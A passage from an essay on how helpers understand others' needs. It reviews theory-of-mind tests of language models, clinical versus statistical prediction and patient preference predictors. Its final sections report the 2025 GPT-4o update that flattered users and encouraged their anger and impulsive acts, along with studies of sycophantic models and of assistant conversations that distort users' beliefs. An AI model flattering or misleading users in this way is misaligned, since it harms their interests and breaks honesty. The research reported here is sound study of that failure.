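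In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers studied people much more like the nephew. They tested just over 100 male prisoners, whom they had also assessed for psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and manipulation. Each man saw pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. In some pictures the figure could see all the dots, and in others some were behind him. The prisoners had to say how many dots they could see themselves, or how many the figure could see.

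Most people are slower to count the dots they can see when a figure in the scene sees a different number, even though the figure's view is irrelevant. Drayton and colleagues found less of this interference in male prisoners with more psychopathic traits. When asked what the figure could see, these men were not noticeably worse than other prisoners at ignoring their own view. The researchers conclude that these men can take another person's perspective deliberately but are less likely to do so automatically. The prisoners whose own answers were less affected by the figure's view also tended to have more assault charges.

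Psychologists disagree about what this task measures. A figure facing left may draw attention to the left, as an arrow would. But Low and colleagues cite an experiment in which the interference appeared only when people believed the figure could see. Counting dots is also very different from knowing that someone is lonely, and a correlation among prisoners doesn't show that automatic perspective-taking prevents violence.

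If Drayton and colleagues are right, the nephew could work out what his aunt needs whenever he had a reason to, but he would be less likely to notice it when he had none. This fits the prediction drawn earlier from Noddings and Spivak, that indifferent people fall behind when someone's needs change. But the experiment did not test that prediction, because nobody in it had to keep up with changing needs.

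### Imagining and asking

People who care about someone often try to imagine being in her place. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether doing this makes people's judgements of others more accurate. In most of them, the researchers told only some participants to put themselves in another person's position. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and posture, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy.

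Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It didn't help consistently, and if anything it made people slightly less accurate overall, while occasionally making them more confident. Participants who followed it relied less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. For example, an assistant who loves lively restaurants might remind himself that Mrs Okafor is 80, and then wrongly assume she would like to eat at half past five.

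In the last experiment, some participants could talk to their partner about the subject before making their predictions. They became more accurate, while those who only imagined their partner's point of view did not. Eyal and colleagues conclude that people understand others better by getting new information than by thinking harder about what they already know.

A defender of simulation theory could reply that the participants without the instruction were probably imagining the other person's point of view anyway, so the experiments would show only that deliberate extra effort adds nothing. The comparison also somewhat favors talking, because anyone who has just heard the answer should be able to repeat it. But an assistant can often ask in real life too, and people tend to overlook this option when they feel they know someone well. Relatives who have to guess what a patient would want don't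 have this option, because the patient can no longer tell them.

The experiments measured how well people predicted feelings, opinions and preferences. Mrs Okafor can report these better than anyone, but if McLeod is right, she may not know what she needs. Asking her the right question can still help. The assistant will find out what she wants if he asks, "Shall I cancel Sunday?", but he may learn something about what is stopping her if he asks, "Would you go if it were somewhere quieter?" To think of the second question, he must already suspect that noise is part of the reason.

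## Tests of language models

Language models are useful for studying how a helper comes to suspect the right cause, because everything they do is arithmetic, yet nobody writes rules telling them which facts matter in a conversation. If a model understood what someone needed, that would show that computation can produce a grasp of context. This grasp would not have to come from calculative intelligence, since the numbers a network multiplies are not statements about Mrs Okafor's lunch. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can give a model the same story with and without explicit steps and compare the results.

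### The first false-belief results

According to *ToMBench* (2024), two research groups reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on stories like the one about Sally and her marble. Some people took this as a sign that theory of mind had emerged by itself. The same year, Tomer Ullman showed that trivial changes to the stories could produce wrong answers. In one version, a woman looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 answered that she would believe it was full of chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and indirect requests but had trouble recognising a faux pas. The faux pas test was the only one on which LLaMA-2 did better than people, as Cuzzolin notes, but follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA-2 may simply have tended to answer that the speaker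 didn't know.

### Stating a belief and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models can use a belief as well as state it. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model then answers three separate questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
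3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to draw on ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers had approved in every respect. The stories are about things like second-hand goods, medical products and locked phones.

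Guessing would give a score of about 50% on each question. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
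| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5% of the stories and about behaviour in 64.4%. So in at least 34% of them, it correctly answered that the character didn't know about the problem but then predicted that she would act as if she did.

Several scores on the third question are far below 50%, which rules out guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary by what the story had told them instead of by what she could have known. They might also have taken "reasonable" to mean that things turned out well, and things didn't turn out well for Mary. But when Gu and colleagues reworded the question for three of the models, none scored above 30%. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

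The high scores on the first question should also be read with some caution, because every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the problem and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on this question but only 49.3% on the third. The larger models may well have worked out what each character could know, but these scores alone don't prove it.

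### Explicit steps and the right hint

Telling a model to think step by step did not consistently improve its score. GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 62.8%, but Llama 3.1 405B's fell from 58.2% to 57.2%. Neither model reached 40% on the question about reasonableness, nor did Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one story that GPT-4o got wrong, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o wrote that because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and the neighbour would care about safety, the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. The answer is orderly, but it doesn't address whether the neighbour could know about the snake. This omission closely resembles the difficulty Dreyfus raised about relevance.

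A hint about what was relevant helped the models much more. Gu and colleagues told them to think carefully about what each person was aware of, and also showed them their own answers to the first question. With this help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, averaged 97.1% across the three questions.

The hint can work even without an answer in it. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of answers and doesn't write text. They gave it 200 of SimpleToM's questions about behaviour in four ways:

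| What Jev received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The story and the question about behaviour | 65.0% |
| The same, with the awareness question added but not answered | 80.5% |
| The same, with Jev's own answer to the awareness question | 88.5% |
| The same, with the opposite of Jev's answer | 75.5% |

Adding a question about awareness was enough to produce most of Jev's gain, and Jev scored higher even with the opposite answer than with no question. When Chung and colleagues replaced all its answers to this question with "no", Jev still scored 88.5%, so the gain doesn't show that it had inferred anything about the particular character. Most other models of this type did worse with the extra question, so the effect isn't general.

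People also fail to use what they know about someone else's point of view. Gu and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which adults often pick up an object that the person giving the instructions cannot see. The difference may be one of degree, but it matters for a helper. An assistant might know that Mrs Okafor can't hear in loud rooms, and say so if asked, but not think of it when choosing a restaurant.

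### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-5 had not closed the gap, and progress has been uneven. o1-preview did much better on both of the harder questions than o1, the finished model that followed it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, retested the gap in October 2026 on three small models that anyone can download. They measure it as a simple difference:

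gap = accuracy at recognising mental states − accuracy at applying them

Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model what the character knew raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a little training on a similar question, with its answer, raised it to 69.7%. Saxena and colleagues see two possible explanations for the gap. Either the model lacks some of the reasoning the task requires, or it has the relevant knowledge and often fails to apply it. The effect of the reminder favours the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because such help may also supply something the model lacked.

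Help with one kind of question sometimes lowered accuracy on another. When Llama received a worked example, its accuracy on questions about behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap between recognising mental states and applying them also depends on the test. It was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, another set of stories. On DynToM, which follows people's mental states through a series of connected scenes, one of the models applied them better than it recognised them.

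DynToM is the closest of these tests to looking after someone over several months, and all three models did poorly on it. GPT-oss-20B got 13.0% right, about what guessing would achieve with seven or eight possible answers. The best form of help raised this only to 14.4%. Llama improved more, from 19.7% to 32.6%, when it was given answered examples.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Gu and colleagues report 88.1% for awareness and 38.5% for behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, a gap about 20 points smaller than Saxena and colleagues found for the same model. Chung and colleagues tested two models released in 2026 on a subset of SimpleToM. Across all three kinds of question, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in their study but 24.4% in the original one, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the 2026 models are better or worse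 than GPT-5. None of the three studies tested the most capable models of autumn 2026, which may have closed the gap between awareness and behaviour.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

SimpleToM tests whether a model can predict or judge what somebody else does. A helper must also decide what to do. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them.

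They tested both with rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who repeated one move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point a round. The table also gives the regret a player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

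| Player | Predictions correct | Regret per round | Regret if it acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played little better than chance. An assistant with the same problem might know that someone will cancel if the room is loud, and still book a loud room. Playing all three moves equally is sensible against an unknown opponent, who can't exploit it, but not against one who has played rock for 50 rounds. Riemer and colleagues then told a later model, Llama 3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. It still lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as a simple program that had to learn the game from scratch. *Agentic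 Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, showed the opposite pattern and played better than its own predictions would have allowed. This resembles the friend who always finds the right table and can't explain how. It is some evidence that acting well doesn't depend on being able to state a prediction. The model still had information about its opponent, since its choice of paper reflected that information.

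The same model's regret rose to 0.91 when its opponent in rock, paper, scissors reacted to its moves, but it did very well with reactive partners in a game that rewards coordination. Riemer and colleagues tested mainly models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results do show, though, that testing how well a model predicts can't replace testing how well it acts.

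### Needs that nobody has stated

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell what someone needs, but Gu and colleagues describe a case in which the gap would affect that ability. Matt is a professional athlete who often eats at Bob's Burgers. His AI assistant has read that the restaurant's meat is contaminated with a growth hormone. If the assistant acts as though Matt has read this too, it will predict that he will refuse the burger, so it won't warn him, and he could fail a drug test. Matt wants a burger but needs a warning, which he can't ask for because he doesn't know about the hormone.

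Other researchers have tested whether models can draw out what a person hasn't said. In *UserBench* (2025), Cheng Qian and colleagues had models plan trips for simulated users who started with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually and indirectly. On average, the models gave answers that fitted everything the user wanted only about 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. A model that misses most of these wants will probably also miss needs that the person hasn't noticed, but the study didn't test that.

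Choosing the right question is also hard. *QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, gives models problems that each lack one necessary fact and has them pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but got only 40–50% right on logic and planning problems. They often failed to pick the right question even when they could solve the complete problem. The assistant who asks Mrs Okafor "Shall I cancel Sunday?" makes a similar mistake, though her case is harder because nobody has told the assistant that exactly one fact is missing.

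A helper that can't ask the right question may still accept correction. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, a program that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to one another (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*). If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI's language model may record that she lives in Seoul. When she objects, a second part of the program traces the error to the step that caused it, corrects the record and explains the change to her. SAMI therefore accepts correction, as a carer should, by following explicit steps. But this process starts only when the student objects, so it can't correct a false belief that she also holds.

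### How one model keeps track of beliefs

The theorems about capable agents left open whether an agent that contains a model also computes with it. Researchers can check this in a language model by examining its internals.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) did so in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied Llama 3 70B as it processed short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes is in the bottle. They found that the model answers roughly as follows:

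1. As it processes the story, it tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together with the tag for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it looks back for the place where those two tags occur together, and retrieves the drink's tag, "first".
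4. It uses that tag to look back again and fetch the word "beer".

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another tag that links the two. It uses this tag to add Carla's actions to the information it has stored about Bob.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose another story is about tea and water, and the correct answer is the second drink, water. The researchers take the activity that should carry the tag "second" from that story's run and put it into the run about Bob. The model then answers "coffee", the second drink in Bob's story, so the copied activity must have pointed to a position rather than carried the drink itself. When they copy activity from a later stage, after the model has retrieved the word, the model answers "water".

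This is much stronger evidence than a correct answer, because changing the representation predictably changes what the language model does. In these stories, the language model computes its answers using the information it contains about who believes what. It does this without spelling out steps in words, so this is a clear case of an implicit model that affects its answers.

However, the stories follow a very simple, fixed pattern with two characters and two objects, and a belief in them is just a record of what somebody did or saw. Apperly and Butterfill's "registration" would be enough to produce the right answers. The mechanism doesn't represent why Bob wanted beer or whether he would be better off without it. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from the same family, was right about what SimpleToM's characters knew in 97.8% of stories and about how they would behave in 58.2%. A model may therefore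 be able to look up beliefs well but not do so when a question doesn't mention them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a reason to doubt that good predictions come from an understanding of causes. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict where each planet would go next with great accuracy. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, but it was Isaac Newton who explained them, with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance *r* between them:

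force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The same law covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's laws do not.

To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems. The transformer seemed to use different rules of thumb for different cases. The researchers also gave three general-purpose models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some of the forces and asked for the rest. These models also failed to apply Newton's law, although they can state it.

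In a similar test with the board game Othello, models tended to treat different positions as the same if the positions allowed the same next moves. A system that only has to predict the next move loses little by doing this.

Mrs Okafor's assistant could make the same kind of error. Her actions would correspond to the planets' positions, and her hearing, beliefs and wishes to the forces. A model that had only learned to predict when she goes home early could treat tiredness and trouble hearing as the same, although they call for different help.

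The experiment doesn't show that information about the forces was missing from the transformer. A planet's acceleration can be worked out from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × present position + previous position) / (time between positions)²

Sufficiently accurate predictions would therefore let an observer recover the force per unit of mass, and by the definition used here the transformer would have an implicit model of it. The predictions would have to be very accurate, because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer draws on the law when it learns a new task, and found that it didn't. That test is closer to what a helper must do when Mrs Okafor's circumstances change.

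The parallel with people is weak in two respects. First, the transformer saw only positions, whereas language models learn from text in which people constantly state causes, such as "I stopped going because I couldn't hear a word," and often describe trying something and finding that it helped. This text includes at least reports of interventions, which the data on the planets' paths did not. Second, Vafa and colleagues could tell that the transformer's formula was wrong because they knew the correct one, but nobody has a formula for why Mrs Okafor stays at home. The best available test is therefore whether a model's predictions hold up when something changes.

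### What odd failures and good scores can show

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that a mistake like the one about the transparent bag doesn't show that a model understands nothing, though many people draw that conclusion. The paper treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and general intelligence as having this capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. There are very many kinds of each, and no neutral way to combine them into one score. A system built very differently from a person will probably be good at some things that people find hard and bad at some that they find easy. One absurd mistake therefore shows a blind spot. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence.

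The argument applies equally to successes. When a child passes the Sally test, psychologists can reasonably expect the other abilities that usually come with it in children. Riemer and colleagues point out that we can't assume this of language models, whose predictions and actions may have little to do with each other. So GPT-4's high scores in 2023 didn't show that it had a general understanding of minds, and Ullman's altered stories didn't rule out that a model could have one.

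SimpleToM is harder to dismiss as a collection of odd failures, because the same gap appears across more than a thousand stories and many different models. But the weakness appears under particular conditions, and the effect of a single hint shows how much those conditions matter. For someone choosing a helper, one particular weakness may decide the choice. An assistant that handles Mrs Okafor's pension brilliantly but keeps booking the loud restaurant may be very intelligent in general and still be wrong for her.

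Alon and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the benefits of human theory of mind can be separated from the conditions in which it developed, among people who depend on one another's trust and can be hurt or shut out. The results so far don't settle this. A model trained on many descriptions of loneliness can predict that Mrs Okafor will miss her sister. But a person who has been lonely may think of this without being asked, while the models in SimpleToM often failed to use facts unprompted, even when they had already got those facts right.

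## Formulas, relatives and AI assistants in practice

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared predictions made by people and by formulas about the same individuals to see which came true. The formulas have done well, which is surprising because a friend who has had lunch with Mrs Okafor for years seems better placed to judge her than a formula that uses only her age and a few facts from her file. However, few of these predictions were about what anybody needed.

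### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an experienced professional forms an impression from the facts, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule converts them into a forecast. The rule can be as simple as adding up points. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

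Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1943 study that compared college counsellors with a formula at predicting new students' grades. The counsellors had interviewed each student and had the student's school record, aptitude score, results from several other tests, and an eight-page form about things like hobbies and siblings. The formula used only the school record and the aptitude score, but it did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

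Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. To decide who had won each study, they converted the results to a common scale. For two success rates *p* and *q*, the difference on this scale is

arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*q*

They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a win. If psychiatrists are right half the time, a formula must be right about 60% of the time to beat them:

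arcsin √0.6 − arcsin √0.5 ≈ 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.10

By this standard, formulas did better in 46% of the studies, people did better in about 6%, and the rest were roughly ties. Professional training and experience made little difference. In most of the studies, people had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. People did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview.

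Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the formula, just as Dreyfus's gambler sees why a jockey's fight with the owner matters.

Meehl accepted this, but he wanted to know how often people are right when they think they have found an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts whether Mrs Okafor will go to lunch on 80 Sundays out of 100, and two of its 20 mistakes are due to broken legs. If her friend overrules the formula only on those two Sundays, the friend will be right 82 times. But she may also overrule it on ten ordinary Sundays because Mrs Okafor's voice sounds different. If the formula would have been right on eight of those ten, the friend gains two correct predictions and loses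 eight. That leaves her with 76, four fewer than the formula, even though she spotted both broken legs.

### Whether the contest is fair

Recht thinks the rules of this contest practically guarantee that the formula will win. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them recover. A forecaster who has only the records must give them all the same probability of recovery, *p*. One common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, so a lower score is better. If *q* is the share who recover, the average score is

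*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The average score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Here, a forecast of 0.7 for everyone scores 0.21, while predicting with certainty that everyone will recover scores 0.3. So once the two sides agree to judge predictions by their average score, the best method is to find out how often similar people recovered in the past, provided the future resembles the past.

This argument assumes that both sides have the same facts, but the counsellors had more. They could have treated two students with the same grades differently because one had seemed miserable in the interview, and if they had used such impressions well, they would have beaten the formula. Their failure to do so is a finding about people that the scoring method doesn't explain.

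Recht is more convincing about the limits of the result. Meehl's comparison covers questions with a short list of possible answers and facts that somebody can feed into a rule. That includes "Will she come on Sunday?" but not "What would make Sundays better for her?", an open-ended question of the kind Meehl thought still required a clinician. Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose accuracy within years. A formula for Mrs Okafor's Sundays would need regular updating as her hearing got worse.

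Somebody also has to notice the facts that go into the formula. In a 1941 study, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across all 343 patients, it was right about 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the psychiatrists. But many of the items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form when they talk to a patient. The people in the study were good enough at noticing for the scale to work, but much worse at combining what they had noticed.

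None of these formulas needs a causal model. Having held a job may predict a prisoner's good behavior without causing it, so Burgess's points couldn't show whether finding him a job would help. His points belong to the first of Pearl's levels, observation. Recht quotes a similar complaint by Angelina Wang and colleagues that modern scores for defendants awaiting trial don't help anyone find better ways to intervene.

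Most of the outcomes in this research were events, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a parole violation, rather than wants, needs or interests. Recovery from schizophrenia comes closest to a need, since the illness harms people. But even a perfect prediction of who will recover after a treatment doesn't show who needed the treatment, because some of those patients might have recovered without it.

### Choosing for patients who cannot speak

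In medicine, the choice between a formula and someone who knows the patient can determine whether the patient lives. Suppose Mrs Okafor has a severe stroke and can't tell her doctors whether she would want them to restart her heart. As *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) explains, most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often don't cover the situation. A relative usually has to decide, either by substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, or by the best-interests standard, which means choosing what would be best for her overall wellbeing.

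Researchers can test substituted judgment while patients are still able to answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, and ask the patient which treatments she would want. Then they ask her relative to predict her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies and found that relatives and other representatives were right 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would appoint, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy either.

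*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that such representatives are no more reliable than chance. This understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time. But a coin toss may not be the right comparison. If 75% of patients want a certain treatment, someone who answers "yes" for all of them will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about them.

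Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor based on this idea in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. When a patient could no longer speak, a statistical model would estimate her wishes from those of people like her. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version that would use a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts.

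*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Georg Starke and colleagues, 2025) reports the first working test of a machine learning predictor. The researchers used a survey that asked 1,811 people in Switzerland whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographics such as age and sex, a second added information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added what people had said about their values. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

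The hosts of a podcast about the study, Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, recall that the partners were about 58% accurate and that quite a few said they didn't know. If those answers counted as mistakes, the gap would partly reflect the partners' honesty about being unsure. Starke and colleagues' third model was personal in that it used each person's answers about values, but it did not learn from anyone's own writing, so the study did not test Earp's proposal.

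The outcome here is a want, specifically what people say in a survey that they would want in a situation they have never been in. Such answers can change once people think about particular cases. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions on their behalf by working through five rounds of scenarios. Nine of them changed at least one of their initial preferences. One participant lowered the pain and cost they would accept from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would only prolong life in a burdensome way. The sample is tiny, but a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to foresee. A predictor can therefore match someone's answer on a form and still be wrong about what she would say a year later.

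### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Some ethicists object that a predictor could be right about a patient and still not respect her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes their view that a medical decision should follow from the patient's own values, not from correlations with her age, race or income. Suppose a model predicts that Mrs Okafor would refuse resuscitation because most women of her age and education refuse it. She would refuse, but her reason is that she watched her husband die in intensive care. The model did not use that reason, and it would have made the same prediction if his death had left her wanting doctors to try everything.

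One reply is to make predictors more personal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), whose authors include Earp, Rid and Wendler, explains that people often see substituted judgment as a way of respecting a patient's former autonomy, because it bases the decision on what she valued when she could still choose. A language model trained on thirty years of Mrs Okafor's letters might pick up what her husband's death meant to her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this reply. There is some reason for doubt, since even that model would have learned mostly from other people's writing.

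A simpler reply is that relatives don't meet the standard either. A daughter may answer from her own fear of losing her mother rather than from her mother's values. If the daughter guesses wrong, Mrs Okafor gets a treatment she would have refused, which hardly respects her. Mrs Okafor could also say in advance whether she wants her doctors to consult a predictor. Its answer would still rest on correlations, but using it would be her own choice.

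This reply works for what the patient wants, but it doesn't follow that a predictor can identify what she needs or what would be good for her. If Mrs Okafor would refuse treatment because she wrongly believes that it never works, a perfect predictor would reproduce her mistake, and so would a perfect simulation of her thinking. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors in best-interests decisions as well. In that role, a predicted preference would be evidence about what is good for her, and her doctors would still have to consider other evidence, such as how much pain she is in.

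### An assistant that users liked too much

Most people who use AI assistants can speak for themselves, so a developer can ask them whether an answer was good. This approach can go wrong, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

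In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following week, OpenAI explained how this had happened. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI had added one based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

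A made-up example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose Mrs Okafor tells an assistant that she is going to stop seeing her sister and asks whether she is right. A candid reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for likely approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight that the developer gives to approval, the totals are:

candid reply: 8 + 5*w*
flattering reply: 6 + 9*w*

The candid reply scores higher when *w* is below 0.5. Above that, training will favour flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the candid reply is still better by the developer's measure of quality.

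Before its release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had no figures to weigh against the good results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

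Meehl's comparison of experts with statistics only works when both predict the same outcome. In this case, the statistics correctly indicated that users would like the model, while the testers were reacting to something else, which nobody had measured. The testers' vague impression was right and the statistics were misleading, but this doesn't contradict Meehl, because his conclusion gives no reason to prefer a good measure of the wrong outcome.

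A thumbs-up records what a user wants at that moment, since users usually click it as soon as they have read the answer. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Mrs Okafor might be grateful on Monday to be told she is right about her sister, but have nobody to talk to by Christmas.

### Whether approval goes with benefit

The incident shows that training on approval can go wrong, but not how often users like answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model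 or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

So participants seemed to benefit less from the conversations they approved of more, if making up was in their interests. That is a reasonable assumption about most quarrels, but some people are right to stay angry. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions right after the conversation and did not follow up to see whether their relationships suffered.

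In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied 2,302 people representative of the British population. Some of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of these later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, their wellbeing was no better than that of a comparison group. Wellbeing is only a rough measure of people's interests, and 20 minutes of advice from a good friend might not have measurably improved it either. But the result does mean that developers can't treat people's willingness to follow advice as a sign that the advice is doing them good.

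A study of ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude declared that the user's partner was abusive or wrote messages for the user to send unaltered. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed their relationships. Users rated these potentially distorting conversations higher than others. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had sent such a message or acted on such a judgment, which suggests that some users liked the help until they had used it. Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception and kept giving high ratings.

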